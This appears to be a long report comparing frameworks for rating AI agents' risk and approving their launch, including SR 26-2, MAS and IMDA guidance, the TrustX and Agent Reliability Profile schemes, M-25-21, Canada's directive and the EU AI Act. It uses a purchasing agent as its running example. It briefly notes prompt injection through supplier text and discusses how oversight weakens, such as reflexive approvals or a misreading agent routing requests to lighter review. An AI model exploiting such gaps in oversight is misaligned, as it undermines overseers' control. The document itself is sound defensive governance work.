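Some organisations number the categories and multiply the numbers. This looks more precise, but the ranking can depend on how people number the categories, according to a review of 30 papers that recommended grids, published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. For example, on scales where 5 is worst, a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12 and ranks above a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 5, which scores 10. If the team numbers the same categories so that 1 is worst, the scores become 6 and 4. Lower scores are now more serious, so the second risk ranks above the first, although neither has changed.

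People also disagree about what the categories mean. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people's understanding of verbal descriptions varied hugely, even after they received guidance on the terms. Two reviewers may rate the same harm "unlikely" and "possible", and in a grid that difference can move a project up a tier.

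The usual defence of grids is that they help people talk. Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, writes that they keep a workshop on track and provoke discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts many of Cox's points, and adds that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. This defence is plausible, though it comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. If an engineer rates a failure as rare and a purchasing manager has seen it twice this year, they will discover the disagreement as soon as they have to pick a cell.

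A grid is therefore a reasonable way to run a meeting, but it is poor at settling close calls between two tiers. The company can also write down the estimate behind each rating, such as "about once a month, up to $2,000". This won't make the estimate accurate, but it will let someone check it later. Another option is to tie the categories to numbers, as the UK's National Risk Register has done for likelihood, with each category covering probabilities five times as high as the one below.

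### How financial supervisors define materiality

Bank supervisors use a different measure, materiality. In the US guidance of 17 April 2026 (SR 26-2), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation define it by a model's exposure and purpose.

Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can sometimes measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgment, but a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. Either a large exposure or a critical purpose can by itself make a model highly material. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that could make it material.

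The agencies distinguish materiality from inherent risk, a term they use for features that make a model more likely to be wrong, such as complexity, poor inputs and many assumptions. They do not use it to mean risk before safeguards. A complicated model that nobody uses for anything important may have high inherent risk but little materiality. Conversely, the agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. Keeping the two separate lets a reviewer see whether to worry about the model or about what depends on it, which a single score would hide.

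The guidance also advises banks to look at risk in aggregate, because several models can share an assumption or depend on one another. A company that rates each project separately could miss these shared risks. For example, if it runs fifty low-tier projects on one language model, a bad update could disrupt them all at once.

SR 26-2 has a narrow reach. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so each bank has to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk management practices. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reported in April that the agencies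 planned to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. MAS had already studied how selected banks assessed materiality in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Its consultation draft of 13 November 2025 proposed assessing materiality by impact, complexity and reliance, according to the MAS press release that Mondo Visione reprinted as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

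Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes impact as what could happen if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity comes partly from the technology. Reliance is roughly how far the institution depends on the AI instead of on people or other checks. Impact overlaps with the American idea of exposure, and complexity resembles what the American agencies call inherent risk. Reliance has no close equivalent in SR 26-2, and it matters most for agents.

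The purchasing agent, for example, spends about $1.5 million over 250 working days. That would be a tiny exposure for a bank with $30 billion in assets, and restocking supplies is hardly critical. If SR 26-2 covered agents, a large bank could fairly call this one immaterial. A reviewer using the three dimensions in the Singapore draft would probably also rate its impact as low, but would have to record that it runs on a language model that reads text from outsiders, and that the bank relies on it to place orders without a person checking each one. The bank might still choose a low tier, but it would have to consider how the agent works.

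MAS issued its final guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability, risk management throughout the AI's life and control of third-party AI among the main expectations, and reports that institutions may tailor their approach to their own risks. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline puts oversight and risk management systems in the 2027 phase, and life-cycle controls and staff capability in the 2028 phase.

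MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. Any guidance could easily arrive after the first deadline in October, so a bank that already runs agents will probably have to decide for itself how much weight to give their autonomy.

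## Rating an agent's autonomy and powers

Two agents with the same model and department can belong in different tiers if their access rights differ. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can only read data in a sealed test environment with the same product holding credentials for live systems. The vendor's documents fit both equally well, but only the agent with live credentials can damage something customers depend on. Hsu and colleagues therefore assess each deployment separately and identify it by its model version, tools, credentials, settings, operating environment and owner at a stated time.

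Stanford sorts agents by where they act and who receives the results, in addition to assigning risk tiers. With a personal assistant, the main worry is leaked data, because any user can paste in something sensitive. An agent inside a department's workflow often has elevated access, so one mistake can spread through the university's records. An agent that talks to applicants or patients exposes the university to legal claims and public embarrassment. Reviewers can use these categories to decide what kind of harm to look for, but not to estimate how much to expect.

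### What makes an agent riskier

IMDA's framework separates the factors that make a failure worse from those that make it more likely. Impact depends first on the task, since an agent that executes financial transactions has less room for error than one that summarises internal meetings. Access to sensitive data raises the impact, especially if the agent's memory can carry that data from one session to the next. Write access also raises it. An agent that operates a computer and browser as a person would can do far more than one with a few fixed tools.

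Impact also depends on whether someone can undo what the agent did. Moving a wrongly scheduled meeting is easy, but nobody can reliably recall an email to an outsider. IMDA adds that actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, may also be hard to reverse. A purchase can therefore be hard to undo even when the ordering software has a cancel button.

On the likelihood side, an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure, and errors become more likely as the task gets more complex. Outside content adds risk because it can carry prompt injections. IMDA also lists limited visibility into vendor-run agents and the complexity of systems in which several agents interact. Access to external systems appears on both sides of the list because the same connection can let hostile text in and confidential data out.

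IMDA does not assign points or tiers to these factors, so each organisation has to decide how to combine them. It recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. For the purchasing agent, a reviewer would follow a supplier's email from the inbox to every order it could influence.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, used similar factors to set tiers for its own IT support agent, according to its case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer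 approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and putting new software into live use.

This approach rates types of action, so one agent can work under light rules for easy jobs and strict rules for dangerous ones. Its weak point is the sorting, because the Dayos agent itself judges each request's urgency and complexity, and a request it misreads could get less oversight than it needs. The lowest tier also includes requests for access, while the highest includes changes to permissions, so a cleverly worded request might get a permission change treated as an access request.

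### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan the work and make the decisions |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan or take over a task at any time |
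| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Approve, reject or supply something missing, such as a password |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an agent asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. Its model, tools and assignment are the same at every level. At L3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas at L4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. At L5 it researches and writes the whole report alone. Designers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, giving a very capable agent little autonomy or a weak one a lot.

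The purchasing agent would be at L4 if it placed routine orders alone and asked a person only when an order was unusual or something blocked it. A reviewer should also check that the approver is a person, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, in which case an L4 agent may have no human involvement at all.

The labels can cause confusion too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, presents this scale alongside one by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role. The Morris scale uses "consultant" for level 2, where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for level 3, where the AI leads and the person advises. A form that offers "consultant" as an answer needs to specify whether the consultant is the AI or the person.

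Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy level by giving it tasks with a user on standby and finding the least user involvement it needs to reach a set success rate. This could mislead a risk reviewer, because an agent that acts without asking but often fails would need a lot of help to pass the test. It could be rated at a low level even though nothing makes it wait for a person in daily use. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the agent's code instead, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

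### The TrustX classification

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) describes a method for turning an agent's autonomy and powers into a risk tier. A reviewer first identifies the agent's type, such as coding assistant or transaction agent, and checks off properties such as having a goal and being able to act. These answers don't affect the tier. The reviewer then picks one of the five autonomy levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column of the table shows the purchasing agent's scores.

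| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | Whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Full power to execute transactions | 3 |
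| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third-party systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | Team or department | Enterprise or public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Controls no other agents | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
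| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions, or allows inferences | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths or several tools | 2 |

An agent is high-risk if any score is 3 or its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is low-risk only if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.

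Liu and colleagues designed the rule so that low scores could not hide a serious risk, as they can when points are added up, as in Canada's assessment. Their example is a decision-support tool that advises the people who make the final decision. Its average score is only 1.42, so a rule based on the average would make it low-risk. But some of these tools handle regulated medical or financial data, so the example scores 3 for data sensitivity and goes into the high tier.

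Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average never changes an agent's tier, so a reviewer could skip calculating it, although they say it helps separate medium from low. Any score of 3 makes an agent high-risk, whatever its average, and a highest score of 2 makes it medium-risk. The only agents left have twelve scores of 1, so they all average exactly 1.

Their examples also show that a single score can change an agent's tier. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet give their sample agent a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Its total of 15 and average of 1.25 put it in the medium tier. Under their rubric, an agent with full power to execute transactions scores 3, which would make it high-risk.

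The paper's ratings for code autocompletion are also inconsistent. According to one part of the paper, a tool that only suggests code should be low-risk, but in the worked example such a tool is rated medium because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. It gets two 2s and ten 1s, and the highest score determines the overall rating.

The purchasing agent scores 3 for action authority because it places and pays for orders, and 3 for system reach because it deals with suppliers' systems. It scores 2 for reversibility because the company can cancel most, but not all, orders within 24 hours. The highest score sets the tier, so the agent is high-risk, and it would remain so even if the team persuaded a reviewer to lower one of its two 3s. Its twelve scores total 23, an average of 1.92, which would make it medium-risk if the average set the tier and high started at 2.5.

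### Whether one high score should be enough

Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk features should offset a high-risk one. This is convincing for regulated data, since a leak of patient records is just as serious when the agent that caused it has no long-term memory. They also expect early warnings to help developers build guardrails that keep a product viable. They acknowledge that strict rules could discourage useful tools such as ambient voice technology, which went into use in Britain's National Health Service despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in efficiency.

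The drawback is that so many agents can land in the top tier that reviewers can't use it to decide where to start. If only one agent in ten scored 3 on any given dimension, and the scores were independent, about 72% of agents would still have at least one 3. High scores probably cluster in the same agents, which would lower that share, but the paper's seven examples also suggest a crowded top tier. Four are high-risk, three are medium and none is low.

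The sample physical agent, a category that includes self-driving vehicles, totals 23 and averages 1.92, the same as the purchasing agent. A vehicle that can kill a pedestrian therefore falls in the same tier as software that buys office supplies. The controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may include board approval. Few boards would have much to add about a $150 order, and after enough such cases they might start approving everything they are sent.

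A company could keep the rule and still rank agents within the top tier. The physical agent has four 3s, including one for irreversible actions, while the purchasing agent has two. Reviewers could start with agents that have several 3s, or a 3 for irreversibility or regulated data, and require board approval only for those. The purchasing agent would still get a thorough review, which is reasonable because it can spend money and reads text from strangers.

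Stanford likewise puts an AI system in its High tier if it has any one of several features, such as taking actions that are hard to reverse. But its Low tier also covers systems with "any of the following" features, including being easily reversible. An agent that makes easily reversible changes to patient records could match both tiers. A company copying this approach should state that the higher tier applies when a system matches both.

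### Tiers that depend on evidence

What a team writes about its agent on a form may be wrong. In a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, Hsu and colleagues propose that financial firms back each claim about an agent with evidence. Their Agent Reliability Profile states the agent's level of autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it.

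The profile has five autonomy tiers, adapted from scales for self-driving cars. A T0 agent only reads or suggests, and a T1 agent carries out single actions on request. A T2 agent handles a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. A T3 agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or reaches a defined hazard. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks anything outside the agent's limits. If nobody has specified the limits, the agent is "unprofiled", which Hsu and colleagues treat as a problem to fix.

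To claim T2, a firm must show from its logs that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. Switching on an approval screen is not enough. The firm can also test reviewers by adding harmless but wrong requests, which software blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is working at T3 and the firm must classify it as T3.

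If the company had a buyer approve all 40 of the purchasing agent's orders each day, the agent would look like T2 on paper, but a log of 800 approvals a month with no changes and a few seconds spent on each would point to T3. It would take a fairly large number of planted errors to show that the buyer was really checking the orders. A buyer who caught ten out of ten could still be missing up to about a quarter of such errors, at 95% confidence. Hsu and colleagues have not set thresholds for these measures, and say that the link between the logs and the tiers needs testing in the field.

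Unlike Liu and colleagues, they do not assume that more autonomy always means more risk. A T4 agent with a well-tested way of stopping safely may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on a person to step in, because automation bias can lead that person to trust the agent too much. One of their T4 examples is card-fraud software that approves or declines payments in milliseconds within fixed rules. The TrustX method would put it in the high tier if a reviewer rated it L5, however well those rules worked.

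The profile also grades actions in twelve classes by how hard they are to undo. Hsu and colleagues class a trade that the firm can still cancel as "transact—bounded", which they call partially reversible, and a payment as "move funds", which they call irreversible. The purchasing agent has both powers because it places orders and pays for them. If the company let the agent place orders but had its accounts staff release payments after the 24-hour cancellation period, it would remove the agent's irreversible power and keep most of the convenience.

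Evidence can come from the firm's own statements (Level 1), its own tests (Level 2) or an independent assessor's tests (Level 3). A profile's headline level is the lowest level reached on any of its four parts, so independently tested controls cannot make up for an untested claim about autonomy. The profile doesn't convert its four parts into a single risk tier, so a company would still need its own rule to decide, for example, that a T3 agent that moves funds needs senior review.

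### A formula for impact, autonomy and tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, published in July, calculate a tier from three numbers. Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds points for each tool the agent has:

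- 0.5 for reading internal data
- 1 for reading external data
- 2.5 for making reversible changes
- 5 for making irreversible changes

The tool score stops at 20. The risk score is then:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which is the highest-risk tier here but the lowest-risk tier in the TrustX method. Agents that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and those with lower scores are in Tier 3.

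The cap on the tool score stops a long list of harmless tools from inflating the result. One of the paper's invented agents has 60 tools that only read internal data. Simply adding the tool points to impact times autonomy would give it 32 and rank it near the most dangerous agents, but the formula gives it 9.2, which is in the lowest-risk tier. However, the cap also hides how serious the tools are, since forty tools that read internal data reach the same 20 points as four that can wire money.

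Because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy, human approval also lowers the score a lot. An agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score gets 13.4 if a person approves every action, which puts it in the lowest-risk tier. If the approver is only clicking "yes" and the agent really works at autonomy 4, the score is 29.6, in the highest-risk tier. Misjudging how the approver behaves can therefore move the agent across the entire scale, which is a good reason to ask for the log evidence that Hsu and colleagues want.

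Suppose the company gives the purchasing agent an impact of 3 and, because nobody reviews routine orders, an autonomy of 4. Its five tools (one for checking stock, two for reading supplier pages and emails, one for placing orders and one for paying) would give a tool score of 10. The agent's overall score would be 11.2, which is in the lowest-risk tier, whereas the TrustX rule puts the same agent in the highest. Raising the impact to 5 would give 16 and move the agent to the middle tier. Even an impact of 10 would give only 28, just short of the top tier.

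The formula depends so heavily on the impact score that someone other than the project team should set or check it. Narayanan and Nagaraj assign this to the business owner and require a countersignature from the chief risk officer or a delegate. Both would still need a clear definition of impact, because the paper's benchmark for a score of 10 includes the absence of human confirmation, which the autonomy score already measures.

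### Rating agents that work together

Under the TrustX method, a system of several agents takes the tier of its highest-rated member. This stops a company from hiding a risky agent among safe ones, but it can miss risks that arise only from the combination. Suppose one agent forecasts demand from recent orders, and another places orders to meet the forecast. Together they form a feedback loop that neither contains alone. A single mistaken order could raise the forecast, which would trigger more orders. The pair should score 3 for temporal coupling even if each agent scores 1 or 2.

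Hsu and colleagues propose recording what a group of agents can do as a whole. In their example, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can complete an action that none could perform alone. IMDA warns that testing agents one at a time cannot predict everything they will do together, because they may interpret a task differently or pursue conflicting goals. A sensible approach is to score the group as if it were one agent with all its members' powers, then use the resulting tier or the highest member's tier, whichever is higher.

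A rating is also little help in deciding what to do when one agent in a chain breaks. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a scheme in which an agent that fails its tests blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or indirectly, but the blocked agents keep their tiers. When they simulated 17 agents and made one fail, six others stopped and ten kept working. Keeping tier and status separate makes sense because when a report-writing agent's data source fails, nobody should trust its reports until the source is working again, but the agent's design is no more dangerous than before.

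When a firm's staff build agents on a shared platform, there can be too many agents to rate one by one. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. They suggest rating the platform once, based on the most that any agent on it could do, and letting each agent inherit the platform's controls. This saves a lot of work, but one flaw in the platform would undermine the risk profile of every agent that relies on it.

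### Whether a hard limit should lower the tier

A team may argue that its agent belongs in a lower tier because software restricts it. For example, the purchasing agent's team could argue that a spending cap gives the agent less than "full" power to execute transactions, so its action authority score should be 2 instead of 3. The argument has some merit, because capped and uncapped agents would otherwise look the same in the register.

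A spending cap is a safeguard, like encryption or monitoring, and leaves the agent able to pay. A lower tier would be justified if the agent had no payment tool or credentials, because someone would have to grant it new access before it could pay anyone. An administrator may be able to raise a cap in a minute, and a configuration error could disable it unnoticed. Hsu and colleagues expect tests to find controls that a firm has documented but never configured.

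The purchasing agent should therefore keep its rating of 3 for action authority and stay in the high tier. The cap should count only toward its residual risk. Under IMDA's framework, organisations similarly assess the use case first, then set limits, and then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Which methods organisations have tried on real agents

Dayos has used its tiers on every internal IT request since it replaced its previous ticketing system. The replacement took 45 days and cut annual licence costs by $121,000. Dayos's account shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that the tiers are right. Stanford's risk page gives no results for its tiers either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, chose its products partly by a criterion that matches level 2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues.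 This applied one boundary of the scale to real products but did not test whether higher levels bring more harm.

The other methods have less evidence behind them. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative, and none comes from an assessment of a specific system. The Responsible AI Institute, where they work, includes the twelve dimensions in a testing programme for financial firms, but its description of the programme gives no outcomes. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their approach only in simulation, on agents whose impact and autonomy scores they chose themselves. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments.

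Their plan starts with a modest test of whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Before adopting any of these methods, a company can try something similar by asking two reviewers to rate the same ten agents separately. With the TrustX method, they should compare the scores of 3 first, because a disagreement over one of them can change an agent's tier.

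## Approvals before a system goes live

A risk tier is useful only if it changes what a team must do before launch. In the lowest tier, the team may need only a register entry and its manager's agreement. A high tier usually adds testing, a written assessment, a reviewer from outside the project and approval from someone more senior. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor applies the same principle to human oversight. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter methods where the risk is lower (EDPS, 2026).

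### Three schemes compared

M-25-21 and Canada's directive bind government bodies, while the EU's AI Act also binds companies. The three differ most in who gives final approval.

| | M-25-21, high-impact AI | Canada's directive | EU AI Act, high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work before launch | Testing and an impact assessment | Impact assessment at the design stage and again before production | Risk management, data checks, technical documents and a conformity assessment |
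| Independent check | Someone in the agency who took no part in development | At least one expert at Levels II and III, two at Level IV | An outside body for regulated products and some biometric systems; other providers assess themselves |
| Human involvement | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | More at higher levels | The provider builds in ways to oversee and stop the system; the deployer assigns competent people |
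| Who permits the launch | The official who signs for the risk | An official whose rank rises with the level | Usually no official; the provider signs a declaration of conformity |
| Trials | Exempt if certified and limited | Exempt only if they affect no real clients | Allowed in real conditions for up to six months, with one extension |

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must:

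- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

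An agency must still test a system when the vendor refuses to share its code. Vought tells agencies to query the service and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, benefits, data and costs, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and when the agency will reassess it. The independent reviewer looks for concerns and gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the comments and sign. The memorandum gives the reviewer no veto, so the official can launch the system despite a critical review.

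Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must also track the certification centrally, let people opt in or out when possible, and still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 doesn't define "limited", so a pilot that keeps growing could become a full service without meeting the full requirements.

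The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows, or states that it has none.

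### After the American deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. M-25-21 has no separate procedure for extending the deadline, so an agency that was running late could seek a waiver, run a genuine pilot, switch the system off or decide that the use was not high-impact.

Brookings found gaps in the safeguard information for most high-impact systems in use, which suggests that many agencies had a lot left to do. OMB released the inventory behind that finding 11 days after the deadline, but the inventory covers 2025, so it can't show how many systems complied in April.

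FedScoop reported that some agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around the deadline. A waiver needs a risk assessment and yearly renewal, while a decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact needs only written documentation. An agency with no waivers may therefore have met every requirement, or it may have reclassified its difficult cases. An auditor would need to read the published summaries of both waivers and these decisions, then check a sample of systems to see whether the tests took place.

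### Canada's requirements by level

Canada amended its directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The peer review row below follows the current rules in the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The next two rows come from the consultation draft that preceded the amendment, the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the last row gives the rule before the amendment.

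| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, current | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement, 2024 draft | System may decide; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval, 2024 draft | Assistant Deputy Minister for the programme | Same as Level I | Deputy Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |
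| Approval, before June 2025 | None | None | Deputy Head | Treasury Board |

The draft's main change to approvals was to make a senior official accountable for the launch of even a Level I system. The adopted directive differs from the draft in at least the numbering of its peer review clause, so a department should confirm the approver in the adopted text. The older version also required a person to make final decisions at Levels III and IV. Under either version, a department could not launch an agent that makes Level III decisions by itself, even with a senior official's approval.

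Peer reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience. They check the impact assessment first, because the resulting impact level determines requirements such as the approver's rank. If they find discrepancies that could change the level, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Their final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response, and the Assistant Deputy Minister considers the report and the response before the launch. The department must also publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into production.

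The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It recommends several reviewers at every level where review applies, though the minimum at Levels II and III is one. It also recommends choosing experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, because each could have a reason to be lenient.

### The EU's duties for providers and deployers

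The EU Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, make the system suitably accurate and secure, and give deployers usable instructions. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration and, for most Annex III systems, register the system in the EU database. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

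Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Public bodies and certain private deployers, including many lenders that score consumers' credit, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

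These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the Commission may limit duties that duplicate equally protective product law, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to the same recitals, the delay is partly due to the late creation of national authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. A provider that needs an outside assessor should therefore book one early.

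### Extra approvals for autonomous high-risk systems

None of the three schemes has a separate launch procedure for agents. IMDA's framework covers agents specifically, but it is voluntary. For any high-risk agent that can act without a person's consent, a company can combine the schemes and the framework into six approvals.

The company first needs to name an owner for the system. M-25-21 requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, and IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities clearly among staff and vendors. The approver should see the owner's name, a stand-in's name, and proof that both have the authority to stop the agent. The approver should send the form back if it names as the owner a committee, a vendor, or an engineer who would need permission to switch the agent off.

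Someone outside the project should then review the system, as M-25-21 and Canada's directive require for the systems they cover. For an agent, the reviewer needs a full list of its tools and a record of test runs, because a description of its purpose doesn't cover everything it can do. The approver should see the reviewer's assessment of the risk tier, each major finding and the team's reply. An unresolved major finding is a reason to refuse approval. The reviewer may also conclude that the task doesn't need an agent. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some uses better. For example, a simple script could reorder printer paper without reading supplier emails.

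Security staff approve the agent's permissions separately. M-25-21 does not replace the federal process for authorising information systems, so an agency may have an approved impact assessment and still lack permission to connect the system. In Canada, the peer reviewer confirms that the department has completed a security assessment and obtained authority to operate. For OpenClaw agents, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The approver should see the results of those attempts and a reason for every permission. Security staff might refuse one permission and approve the rest, for example by letting an agent read supplier records but not change bank details.

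The executive who approves a launch should be able to absorb the loss if it goes wrong. Under Canada's draft, the head of the department approves Level III systems and the Treasury Board approves Level IV systems. M-25-21 requires large agencies to have an AI governance board but does not require that board to approve each launch. A company could require approval from its own board only for agents that might kill someone or threaten the firm's survival. Directors would need a page giving the worst plausible loss, the residual risk and any reviewer's dissent. They could refuse to let the agent act on its own but allow it to prepare drafts.

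The approver also needs evidence that someone can stop the agent. M-25-21 requires a fail-safe only where practicable, and the EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems, not others, to provide a means of stopping them. A dated test is better evidence than a diagram of a stop button. It should record who stopped the agent, how long it took, whether scheduled jobs kept running and what happened to unfinished actions. If the agent runs all night and the only person who can stop it works office hours, the approver should refuse approval or restrict the agent's hours.

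Finally, the approver agrees to a staged release. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. For each stage, the approver should see what the agent may do, who could be harmed by a mistake, how long the stage lasts and which results would allow the next one. The team should write down these conditions before the stage starts, because once it has seen the results, it can choose a threshold they already meet. If the approver refuses the next stage, the agent stays at its current stage or returns to an earlier one.

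A pilot can still cause harm. Canada's draft counts a beta test as production if its outputs affect real clients. That is a sensible rule for companies too, because an agent that places only ten real orders in a pilot can lose money on all of them.

Refusals can also be partial and temporary. Dayos, for example, bars its IT agent from certain actions but will reconsider some of them once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in real settings. A written refusal should include a condition like this, so the team knows what would change the decision.

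### How launch approval fails

An approver who needs the launch to succeed has a reason to overlook problems. This applies to the programme officials whom Vought encourages agencies to trust with risk decisions, and to Chief AI Officers, who must promote AI adoption and also grant waivers. In Canada's draft, the Assistant Deputy Minister who runs the programme approves its Level I and II systems. Letting these officials decide has some merit because they will have to explain any failure. But for a high-tier agent, the outside reviewer should be able to take a disagreement to someone whose targets do not depend on the launch.

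Waivers can become routine because renewing one is easier than fixing the problem. M-25-21 sets no limit on renewals, and annual certification helps only if the officer looks at new evidence each year. A company could let each waiver expire after 90 days and require a more senior executive to approve a second renewal. It should also count how many high-tier systems operate under waivers. If half of them lack the same test, either teams can't meet that requirement or the company has stopped enforcing it.

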